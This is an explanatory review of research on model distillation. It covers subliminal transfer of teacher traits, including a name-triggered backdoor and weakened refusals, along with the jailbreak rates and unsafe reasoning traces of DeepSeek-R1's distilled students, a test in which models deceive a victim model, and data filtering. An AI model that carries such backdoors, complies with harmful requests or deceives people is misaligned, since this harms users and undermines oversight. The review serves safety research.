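An ability passed to the student much more easily when the student already partly had it. The original model correctly counted how often a letter occurred in a list of words 27% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to do this with 98% accuracy and had it answer 11,000 general instructions unrelated to letters or spelling. A student trained on the text of those answers reached 44%, and training a different set of weights raised this to 60%. A student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27%. Nemotron, a student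 from another model family, didn't improve when trained on the teacher's answers, although it learned to count letters well when trained on the task directly.

The amount of text matters too. The researchers gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, and students picked up part of this behaviour from number sequences. Students trained with soft labels answered 23.5% of such prompts in French after 90,000 sequences. Students trained on text alone first answered such a prompt in French after about 3.4 million sequences, and their rate peaked at 17%. Mansurov and colleagues' students trained on 3,000 texts, so their failure to inherit a backdoor from text doesn't show that a much larger collection would be safe.

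Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found a similar pattern with animal preferences. The teacher's favourite animal stood out from all the others in only 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 lists of numbers, but in 14 with 40,000 lists. Lists written by a teacher trained on school mathematics also improved students' mathematics. The researchers interpret what the students inherited as a general tendency towards problem-solving, which would be closer to letter counting than to a new fact. Some traits also passed between model families, though less reliably.

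### Why a preference passes more easily than a technical fact

A student model that learns to favour owls from its teacher's numbers had already learned what an owl is, so the numbers only had to shift its preference towards one familiar animal. Choosing one of 16 animals takes 4 bits of information. Specifying an unfamiliar procedure with ten steps and 50 plausible options at each step takes about 56 bits, and the student must also learn which question the procedure answers. A long list of numbers could hold far more than 56 bits, but it would carry the procedure only if each detail happened to shift the teacher's choice of numbers in a distinct way.

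The steering-vector explanation suggests the same difference. Adding one vector to the activations pushes the model in roughly the same direction whatever the question, which could work for a taste for owls or a generally malicious attitude, but separate facts need different answers to different questions. Subliminal learning can go somewhat beyond a single vector, since Dubiński and colleagues' best letter-counting student scored 60%, compared with 49% for the best vector they could find. But that student was improving a skill it already had.

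Willingness to cause or assist harm is closer to a preference than to knowledge, and students pick it up fairly well from a teacher's ordinary answers. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in two teachers, then trained copies of the original models on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. Suppressing refusals made the teachers comply with more harmful requests, and the students acquired up to 61% of that increase in one model family and 32% in the other.

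A student can also pick up behavior from a teacher in a different model family. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students on correct answers to science and reasoning questions, written either by a teacher that tended to accept harm to people or by one that tended to avoid it. In separate tests of business decisions, a student from a different family avoided the harmful option 28% of the time after training on the first teacher's answers and 52% after training on the second's. About 2% of the tokens, many of them ordinary words, accounted for a large part of the difference. Both teachers started from the same model and scored about the same on tests of knowledge, so the students' choices could differ this much without one teacher knowing more than the other.

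## Whether reasoning traces add facts or better use of known facts

A student trained on sampled text can learn any fact in the text, and a reasoning trace usually contains many more facts than the answer does. It also shows how the teacher reached the answer. A student that scores higher after training on traces may therefore have learned new facts or become better at using facts it already had. The difference matters for safety because a developer can search traces for hazardous facts but can't remove good planning from them without making them useless for training. Nearly all the evidence comes from harmless proxy tasks, mostly mathematics problems and some science questions.

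### What a trace contains that the answer lacks

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyses a reasoning trace in which a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 works out how many binary digits the hexadecimal (base 16) number 66666 has. The model reaches the correct answer, 19, after more than 40 sentences, then checks it for about 30 more.

The model began by recalling that each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which gave 5 × 4 = 20. It then doubted this and converted the number to decimal instead. The result, 419,430, lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 binary digits. Faced with two different answers, the model repeated the conversion, got 19 again, and suggested that the first method had counted a leading zero. (It had, because a hexadecimal 6 is 0110 in binary.)

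| Part of the trace | Example | What a student could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | One hexadecimal digit is four binary digits | The fact, and a situation in which it is useful |
| Intermediate result | The number is 419,430 in decimal | To write out the steps between question and answer |
| Rejected option | 20, which counts a leading zero | Which plausible answer is wrong, and why |
| Check | Repeating the conversion when two methods disagree | When to doubt a result, and what to do about it |

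The number 419,430 is useless for other problems, but writing it down breaks one difficult prediction into several easier ones. The rejected option adds the information that 20 is a tempting mistake, which can't be learned from the answer "19" alone. Much practical laboratory knowledge is about what goes wrong, so rejected options could be especially informative in traces on hazardous subjects. A check may contain no new facts, and it helps only if the student can carry it out correctly.

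Bogdan and colleagues had a language model label the sentences in 20 traces on ten mathematics problems. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and expressions of doubt, including changes of approach, 14%. The "recalled facts" included details repeated from the question, so less than 20% of the sentences were facts from the model's memory.

For each sentence in a trace, the researchers also had the model rewrite the trace from that sentence onwards 100 times, to see how much the sentence affected the final answer. Plans and changes of approach had more effect than recalled facts or calculations. In the hexadecimal problem, the most influential sentence proposed converting the number to decimal. But the researchers had chosen problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so it must already have known enough to solve them. Recalled facts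 might matter more in problems that depend on obscure knowledge.

Those results are about how a model uses its own trace. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tested what a student learns from traces by damaging them before training. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps lowered students' performance far more than changing the content of individual steps. A shuffled trace still contains its facts, so the facts alone can't explain why intact traces work so well. Students trained on only the worked solution at the end of each trace didn't learn strong reasoning either.

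### Accuracy and capability

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate new knowledge from better reasoning by measuring both accuracy and capability. Accuracy is the chance that a model answers correctly in a single attempt, averaged over all the questions. Capability is the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. If a model has a chance c of answering a question correctly, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

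1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

The researchers mostly used 256 attempts. In their example, one model answers two questions correctly 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time. Its accuracy is 60% and its capability 85%. Another model answers each of the three correctly half the time, so its accuracy is 50%, but its capability is nearly 100%.

A model that fails a question 256 times in a row probably has less than a 1.2% chance of answering it correctly on any given attempt. Kim and colleagues treat such questions as beyond the model's existing abilities. If distillation enables a student to answer them, the student must have gained more than consistency.

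The researchers compared three versions of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The first was the base model. The second was the student that DeepSeek had made from it and released, using about 800,000 samples from R1. The researchers trained the third themselves on traces from QwQ-32B, a different reasoning model, with up to four correct traces per problem. They used problems from the MATH training set that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, so they expected the traces to pass on reasoning patterns but no new knowledge.

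On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the DeepSeek student had a capability of 70.0%, against the base model's 56.7%. Giving the base model 512 attempts didn't raise its score. The student trained on solvable problems did better than the base model when both had few attempts, but the advantage disappeared with more attempts. On MATH-500, another test, its accuracy rose from 60% to 68%, mostly through problems the base model already solved fairly often. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation increases capability only when it introduces new knowledge.

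### Other explanations for the DeepSeek student's gain

The difference on the AIME is only four problems out of 30, with the DeepSeek student solving 21 and the base model 17. The MATH-500 results point the same way. The base model had solved 18 of the MATH-500 problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. The student trained on solvable problems failed every attempt at seven of these, while the DeepSeek student failed every attempt at two. Some of these losses are probably chance, because a model with a 1-in-256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 256.

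A bigger problem is that the two students differed in much more than whether the base model could already solve their training problems. The base model solved 97.2% of the 7,500 training problems at least once, so the filter removed only about 210. The remaining problems could supply at most about 29,000 traces. DeepSeek used 27 times as many samples, from a different teacher and different questions. A fairer test would use the same teacher and the same number of traces, and vary only whether the base model could solve the problems.

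Solvable problems can still have traces that contain new facts. Someone who can count the binary digits of 66666 by writing them all out might learn the logarithm formula that the model in the example also used. The researchers controlled which answers were new to the student, but not which facts in the traces were new to it.

A student model can also become more capable without learning any new facts. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.07% of attempts, and has a 17% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If better planning and checking raise its success rate at each step to 60%, it solves the problem in 4.7% of attempts and is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. The improvement would look like new knowledge, even though the model had only become more reliable at using what it already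 knew.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows more clearly that a student can improve without new facts. They trained the base model on correct answers from a version of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning, and so had no teacher's text to learn facts from. The base model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, compared with only 63.4% when it was trained on its own correct answers. Most of the gain must have come from better use of what the base model already knew.

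That gain of nearly 12 points is larger than the 8 points from QwQ-32B's traces, although QwQ-32B is a far stronger model. The student trained on solvable problems may therefore have learned its teacher's reasoning rather badly. One possible reason is that the traces were too long for the student. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math models support only 4,000 tokens of text, and reports extending that limit before training on long traces. Kim and colleagues don't mention extending it. But they got a similar result with Qwen2.5-3B, which isn't a mathematics model, so the limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

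*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) interpreted the same kind of gain differently. It found that a larger DeepSeek student, with 7 billion parameters, was also more capable than its base model, and credited new reasoning patterns. That comparison can't separate new reasoning patterns from new facts either. Some evidence suggests that capability can also grow without a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve, although other studies found that it didn't.

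### Wrong traces and mastered problems

If students mainly learned facts from traces, wrong traces should teach them much less than correct ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested this by having Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. About 22,000 traces ended in the correct answer and 26,000 in a wrong one. The researchers trained separate students on each group and averaged their scores over five mathematics tests:

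| Student | Before | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these students and a second set trained with a different loss, training on wrong traces produced 94.7% of the gain from correct ones. Students trained on wrong traces improved even on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those problems from wrong traces and 23.3 from correct ones, so it can't simply have memorised the wrong answers.

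In another experiment, the researchers used only problems that the student could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. This left 444 problems for a student with 8 billion parameters and 643 for one with 14 billion. Training on many traces for each of these problems helped about as much as training on 3,000 random problems. In general, the variety of problems made little difference. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% whether it trained on many traces for each of 500 problems or a few for each of 16,000. If the gains had come from new facts, the larger set should have helped more.

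Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches structured reasoning, but they don't rule out some transfer of knowledge. They also note that many of the wrong traces were nearly correct. In one, the teacher had to multiply a long series of fractions. Its trace included the key step, that most of the terms cancel, but started the series one place too late. A student could still learn the method from this trace. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that a trace lacks useful facts, and the 94.7% doesn't measure how much of the gain came from reasoning patterns.

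The teacher may also have contained few facts that the students lacked. Qwen3-4B was made by further training Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the students, and the students in the experiment on mastered problems were two to four times its size. The researchers got similar results with a teacher from another family, Gemma3-12B, but they didn't test a teacher chosen for having facts the students lacked.

### Where the gain came from

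Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with students trained on science questions. They tested these students on mathematics, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. All scores are percentages:

| Student | Training traces | Mathematics | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | None | 6.9 | 15.9 | 27.3 |
| | Correct | 27.2 | 22.0 | 34.9 |
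| | Wrong | 26.8 | 24.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 19.1 | 16.0 | 45.6 |
| | Correct | 44.6 | 34.8 | 49.0 |
| | Wrong | 43.7 | 36.4 | 49.4 |

Wrong traces again did about as well as correct ones. Science traces also improved the students' performance in mathematics slightly more than mathematics traces did, so the students were probably not learning many mathematical facts from either.

Part of the improvement may come from the students learning to finish a solution and state the answer, rather than from better reasoning. Training on complete traces of any kind would teach them this. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, but both students scored about 16% before training, so they must often have failed to give an answer that the grading software could read. The smaller student still scored below 25% after training, so its GPQA scores are not evidence of how much science it knows.

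The second loss gives a better clue to what the students learned. It is −p instead of the usual −log p, where p is the student's probability for the token. When p is 0.001, the gradient raising the token's logit is about 0.001 with this loss, compared with 0.999 with the usual one. A student trained with −p should therefore learn very little from surprising statements, such as unfamiliar facts. Yet on these mathematics traces, which averaged about 1,300 tokens, all four students did slightly better with −p when they trained on the correct ones. Most of their gain probably came from tokens they already considered fairly likely.

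Longer traces gave the opposite result. When the traces averaged about 9,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.4% with the usual loss and 17.0% with −p. Yu and colleagues think the difference comes from unlikely but important words that signal a change of approach, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Students trained with −p may never have learned to use these words properly, or when to stop. But −p would also have kept them from learning any unfamiliar facts in the long traces, so this result doesn't show whether the lower score came from missing facts or from poorer reasoning.

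### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found that a student's accuracy can improve a good deal without much new knowledge. They seem to differ on capability, but this may be because they tested different numbers of attempts. Yu and colleagues' students also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this rose from 62.8% to 69.5% after training on wrong traces. Kim and colleagues' student was also ahead of its base model with few attempts and lost its lead only with many more. Yu and colleagues didn't report results for 256 attempts, so their students might have lost their lead too.

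Two other studies suggest that traces improve how students use their knowledge. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a small number of a teacher's examples improved a base model more than reinforcement learning did, and attributes this to the student more often trying different approaches and reflecting on its own reasoning. A small set of examples can't supply many facts. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled students got more final answers right than their base models because they tried more solutions and more varied ones, although each solution was less likely to succeed.

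DeepSeek's much larger collection could still have taught new facts as well. If its samples resembled the traces Bogdan and colleagues labelled, which had about 29 recall sentences each, it would contain some 23 million of them. Many would be repeats or restate the question, but others could contain facts new to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most likely, even a modest set of traces helps a student use what it already knows, while a large and varied set can also add knowledge. In experiments with random tables, Tang and Yang also found that skill can pass to a student without many new facts, though their students learned from probabilities rather than traces.

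### Applying this to hazardous subjects

Traces about harmless subjects could be enough to make a student more dangerous if it already has the relevant hazardous facts from pretraining. If a procedure has ten steps and the student gets each one right 80% of the time, it will get the whole procedure right about 11% of the time. If it learns to catch and correct half its mistakes, this rises to about 35%, without any new facts. This is an inference from tests of mathematics and science, and it assumes that the student can recognise its own mistakes. A student can often check mathematics by repeating the calculation, but the only way to find an error in a laboratory procedure may be to carry out the experiment.

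Better reasoning can make up for missing facts less often in biology and chemistry than in mathematics. A student model that lacks a formula may be able to derive it, but many facts in biology and chemistry are known only because someone measured them. A student that lacks those facts would probably need traces that state them, and researchers have found hazardous text in DeepSeek-R1's traces.

In this respect, medicine is a closer stand-in. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) gave the same medical training to two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek student. The DeepSeek student then averaged 38.1% on five medical tests, compared with 52.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o also checked the facts in each reasoning step against medical textbooks and judged 56% of them correct for the DeepSeek student and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two models scored about the same on a separate measure of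 how much each step helped reach the right answer.

R1's way of reasoning therefore didn't make up for weaker medical knowledge. But distillation may explain little of this weakness, because DeepSeek made this student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that may have had less medical knowledge even before distillation.

Very small students may not benefit from traces at all. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on mathematics solutions from teachers ranging from long-winded to brief. The students picked up the long-winded teachers' hesitant style, but in 41 of 54 comparisons they scored below their untrained versions. Learning to write "wait, let me check" therefore doesn't necessarily make a student better at finding errors. The researchers could largely turn the style off, but only by removing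 the part of the weight change that students of the long-winded teachers shared, which made up roughly half or more of the change.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether reasoning traces on a hazardous subject teach a student model new facts or help it make better use of facts it already knows. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested student models on chemical weapons tasks, but they studied a teacher's answers rather than its reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* found that an open model improved at biology partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable, but those gains came from reinforcement learning with web browsing rather than from a teacher's traces.

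A direct test could use O'Brien and colleagues' models, some of which were trained on data with documents related to biological threats filtered out. Researchers could train a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same reasoning traces about harmless subjects, then test both on biological threats. If traces mainly improve the use of known facts, the unfiltered model should improve much more than the filtered one.

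## Open reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download them, and researchers soon began testing how they responded to harmful requests. Unlike most of the experiments above, these tests covered real dangers, such as illegal chemicals and cyberattacks. But nearly all of them measured whether the students would comply, which can change a lot while their knowledge stays the same.

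### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek trained every student on the same 804,745 samples, which its researchers break down in *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Subject | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General (writing, role-play, factual questions and so on) | 177,812 | 1,420 |

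Mathematics and code account for 92% of the tokens and science for about 1%. The science samples still contain about 50 million tokens, five times as many as in the chemistry answers that made Kaunismaa and colleagues' student models better at chemical weapons tasks. DeepSeek doesn't say how many of its science samples are about chemistry. Of the science questions it used for R1's reinforcement learning, 47% were about chemistry and 31% about biology.

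For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek had a model write several traces per question and kept only those that reached the correct answer. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, and removed text that overlapped with benchmark questions. For the general samples, it reused some of the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. None of the filters it describes targeted hazardous content.

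The model that generated the reasoning traces was probably less safe than the finished R1. DeepSeek trained R1 in stages and collected the traces after a first round of reinforcement learning, which focused on reasoning. Only the second round rewarded harmless answers. Elsewhere, however, the researchers describe the samples simply as generated with R1. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning, so they missed the second round's safety training too.

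Five of the six students started from models that had not been trained as chat assistants: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest student started from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so this student is the best one for testing whether distillation weakens existing refusals.

### Science scores without a starting point

On GPQA Diamond, the students scored from 33.8% for the smallest to 65.2% for the largest, compared with 71.5% for R1. DeepSeek does not report the students' scores before distillation, so readers cannot use its figures to calculate how much science they gained.

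It does report a useful comparison for the 32-billion-parameter student. The researchers took the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions, without a teacher:

| Test | Trained without a teacher | Student of R1 | R1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
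| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the first model's score and R1's the student closed. It closed the least in science, where answers depend more on facts that a model can't derive. The student may have picked up more of R1's skill than its knowledge, but it also trained on very little science. The 7-point advantage on GPQA Diamond is only 14 of 198 questions, so some of it could be luck.

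Results on a test of programming facts don't suggest that the student acquired R1's wider knowledge. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), R1 scored 48.2, its 32-billion-parameter student 32.8, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 36.7. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a chat model from the same family, not the student's starting model, so the student's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it lost knowledge in training. But the student didn't outscore the chat model, even though a quarter of its training samples were about code.

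### Less refusal

The clearest change in the students is that they refuse less. In February 2025, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the largest student with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, its actual starting model. They gave both models harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge whether each response was safe. On the two cyber tests and the broad one, a safe response was one that contained nothing to help the person asking. These are the percentages of safe responses:

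| Test | Llama 3.3 | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 requests on many kinds of harm | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| 500 attempts to misuse a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| 200 conversations in which the model is told to deceive someone | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests, and less safe than R1 on the first and third. If it had only moved towards R1's behaviour, it would have ended up between R1 and its starting model. One possible reason is that the traces came from a version of R1 without the later safety training. Another, suggested by Zhou and colleagues, is that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training text is harmless. Their tests can't separate these explanations because they had no student trained on a more cautious teacher's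 answers to the same questions.

The student did better than Llama 3.3 in one respect. Jailbreak prompts that disguised harmful requests succeeded 75% of the time against the student, compared with 82% against Llama 3.3. In some cases, a reasoning model flagged the danger in its trace and gave a fairly safe answer.

*The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, January 2025) found a much larger drop in a chemistry test. The test consisted of requests for ways to make 633 illegal and 633 legal compounds, each worded in five ways. Llama 3.3 blocked 49.7% of the requests for illegal compounds, and the student made from it blocked 7.2%. For a smaller Qwen student, the reported figures were 23.2% before distillation and 8.2% after. These aren't a true before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek made that student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from Qwen2.5-7B as the paper says.

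The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. It counted an answer as blocked if the answer offered no method or contained a warning word such as "dangerous" or "toxic", so a model that gave a method along with a warning passed as safe. A student that gave the same methods without the warnings would score lower even though it was no more helpful. The judges also didn't check whether the methods would work, so the test can't show that the students knew more chemistry.

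In March 2025, researchers at China Unicom, a telecommunications company, published a test with quite different results. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, put risky questions in Chinese to all six students and to instruction-tuned models from the same families. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content. The averages were:

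| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content recognised | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Risky questions refused | 60.7% | 59.4% |
| Responsible replies | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| Harmful replies | 5.6% | 3.1% |

The students refused slightly less often than the models they were compared with, but they also gave fewer harmful replies. The researchers compared five of the six students with models they weren't made from. The exception was again the largest student, which was compared with Llama 3.3, the model it was made from. It refused more often than Llama 3.3 (55.1% against 52.5%) and gave about half as many harmful replies (3.5% against 6.9%).

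The refusal questions were very different from those in the English-language tests, which may be why the results seem to conflict. They covered discrimination and what the benchmark calls violations of values, which include promoting terrorism and spreading violent material, but did not ask for technical help. The researchers also suggest that Llama 3.3 had seen little Chinese in pretraining and learned to handle such questions better from the Chinese text in DeepSeek's samples. The effect of distillation on refusals apparently depends a good deal on the subject and the language.

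Writing out a reasoning trace doesn't by itself seem to make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.1, which can answer with or without a trace, on 20 harmful requests in each of six categories. The requests succeeded 26.7% of the time with a trace and 28.3% without, a difference of two requests.

Even after safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time on DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Jailbreak prompts raised R1's figure to 85.9%. A separate filter on DeepSeek's service brought the jailbreak figure down to 4.3%, but people who download R1 or the models distilled from it don't get that filter.

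Developers can restore some refusals with little loss of ability. The China Unicom team trained the students on about 50,000 more samples, a mixture of safety instructions and reasoning. The students' average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, while their scores on mathematics, science and programming changed by at most about five points. Removing refusals also has little effect on ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) shows that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores almost the same on WMDP whether or not it refuses harmful requests.

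### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

A reasoning model can reveal much of the harmful information in its reasoning trace and then refuse to provide it in its final answer. Zhou and colleagues judged traces and final answers separately, and the traces were less safe on every test they compared. On the broad set of harmful requests, 46.0% of the largest student's answers were safe, compared with 40.4% of its traces. With jailbreak prompts, the figures were 28.7% and 15.3%. R1's traces were also less safe than its answers.

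In the worst cases, the model generated a method for doing what the user wanted, labelled the request harmful near the end of its trace, and then refused. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example in which R1's trace describes in detail how to make an illegal drug. In milder cases, the trace shifted early on to a legitimate alternative and included only general information. The gap between traces and answers therefore overstates how much usable material the traces contain.

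R1 and its student wrote these traces in response to harmful requests, so the results don't show that such traces were among DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, which were mostly solutions to mathematics and programming problems. But a developer who collected R1's responses to chemistry or security questions and checked only the final answers could pass hazardous text on to a student model without noticing.

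Traces can also reveal knowledge that a test of answers misses. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used a standard unlearning method to suppress the hazardous knowledge of the 8-billion-parameter Llama student. The method seemed to work, judging by the student's final answers. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini read the student's traces on WMDP questions, and 19.7% of them still added relevant facts, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed towards the right answer. This is direct evidence that a released student has knowledge related to weapons, which could have come from Llama's pretraining instead of R1.

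### More skill

To test whether the students had also become more useful to someone with bad intentions, Zhou and colleagues looked only at harmful requests that both Llama 3.3 and its student had answered unsafely, which largely removes the effect of refusals. The student's answers scored higher for helpfulness on two reward models (models trained to score the quality of answers), and the researchers found that reasoning models' answers were usually more detailed and better organised.

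This suggests greater skill, but reward models are a weak test of it. They are trained to predict how good an answer will seem in general, so a well-organised answer with a fatal technical error could easily get a high score. Graders can also score an answer higher just because it is longer, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found with their chemistry answers.

The deception test gives better evidence, because success depends mainly on persuasion and very little on rare facts. Each model tried to trick a second model, which played the victim, into revealing information or running malicious software. A grader scored the first model's persuasion, rapport and argument from 0 to 5. Llama 3.3 averaged 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89, so the student closed 27% of the gap between Llama 3.3 and R1.

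Refusals can explain only a small part of this gain. Llama 3.3 made no attempt in 4% of conversations. Even if all of those scored zero, its average in the rest would be 1.68, still well below the student's. The student improved most at building rapport, from 1.09 to 1.68. One weakness is that Llama 3.3 was also the grader and may score its own writing style differently from R1's.

The result may not apply to other kinds of harm, since a model that argues more persuasively won't necessarily be better at planning an experiment. But if DeepSeek's description of the samples is accurate, the result does show that a student can become more capable of causing harm without training on examples of that harm.

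### More knowledge

None of these tests shows that a student learned a hazardous fact from R1. No one seems to have published a controlled comparison of a released student with its starting model on WMDP, a virology test or a cyber knowledge test, either for the R1 students or for newer open models.

Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring what distillation adds. They scored both Qwen2.5-14B and the student that DeepSeek made from it on WMDP, as a baseline for their unlearning experiments. This is the right pair of models to compare, but the study focused on what unlearning removed. In their examples, Qwen2.5-14B answers immediately, while the student writes a reasoning trace first, so any difference in score could come from the reasoning rather than from added knowledge.

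Reasoning alone can greatly raise a model's score on a knowledge test. Qwen3-32B, which can also answer with or without a reasoning trace, scored 37.3% with one and 27.8% without on the knowledge questions of *Encyclo-K* (2025). Its weights were the same both times, so the higher score did not come from new knowledge. If a student gained nine points on WMDP after distillation, reasoning could likewise explain the whole gain.

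The teacher's training also makes it hard to trace where a fact came from. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and R1 started from the same pretrained model as V3. Qwen and Llama may have picked up such answers too. If so, a student could know something that came from an AI model other than R1.

### The missing experiment

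A proper test would start with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the model made by fine-tuning it on R1's outputs, since both can follow instructions and answer in the required format. Researchers would give these two models and R1 the same hazardous-knowledge questions, let all three write a reasoning trace, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The choice of test matters because the starting models can already answer many of the questions. O'Brien and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is related to another student's starting model, scored 72% on WMDP biology. It scored 46% on their stricter version without answer options, which leaves much more room for a student to improve.

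Even a clear gain would need two further comparisons to help identify its source. In one, researchers would train a copy of the starting model on its own correct traces for DeepSeek's questions. Those traces would contain no facts from R1. In the other, they would train a copy on R1's samples with the 10,124 science samples removed. If this second copy improved as much as the student trained on all the samples, the science in R1's traces was probably not the source of the gain.

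If a student beat both copies on questions about obscure facts, but not on questions that a model could answer by reasoning from common facts, that would be good evidence that R1's traces had passed on knowledge. If all three improved equally, the students would still be more dangerous than their starting models, but mainly because they made better use of what they had learned in pretraining.

### Newer open models

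All the safety tests of the R1 students date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released stronger open models. DeepSeek distilled an updated version of R1 into Qwen3-8B. The smaller Qwen3 models came out at the end of April 2025, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes them as consistently better than open models of similar or somewhat larger size. Ministral 3 and Gemma 4 are more recent. Meta has tested several newer open models on WMDP and harder biology tests, but only in their finished form, so the results don't show how much any of them learned from a teacher.

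The R1 results may not apply to the smaller Qwen3 models and Ministral 3. DeepSeek's students trained only on text, whereas these models also learned from their teachers' output probabilities. They also went through more training stages, so a change in refusals could come from a later stage instead of from distillation. To tell which stage caused the change, researchers would need the versions from before and after each one, but developers usually publish only the pretrained and finished models.

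## Filtering, withholding or altering the teacher's outputs

DeepSeek describes no filter for hazardous content in the data it used to train R1's students. Such a filter seems an obvious precaution when the teacher has hazardous knowledge. A company that sells access to a closed teacher can also withhold the teacher's probabilities and reasoning traces from outsiders, or alter the traces so that other models learn less from them.

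Of these measures, only filtering has been studied much using tests of hazardous capability. Studies of withholding or altering outputs have mostly used mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

### Kinds of filter

A developer can start filtering before the teacher writes anything by choosing which prompts to give it. A teacher that receives only mathematics and programming questions will rarely write about weapons. Prompt selection works less well for open-ended questions, because the developer can't predict everything the answers will cover.

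A keyword filter removes every sample that contains a word from a list. It takes little compute, and anyone can see why it removed a particular sample. But it misses samples in which the teacher describes a substance without naming it, misspells the name, or uses a language the list doesn't cover. It also removes safety leaflets and history lessons that contain a listed word.

A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to score how hazardous a text looks. The developer picks a threshold and removes every text that scores above it. A classifier can catch a passage that contains none of the words on a keyword list, but it may fail on kinds of text that were missing from its training examples.

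The developer can also have a general-purpose language model judge each sample against written instructions. Such a judge can follow indirect references and often distinguish a warning from directions. It is expensive to run on large datasets, such as the roughly 4.3 billion tokens of samples DeepSeek used for its R1 students. It may also overlook a dangerous detail if it has less knowledge of the subject than the teacher.

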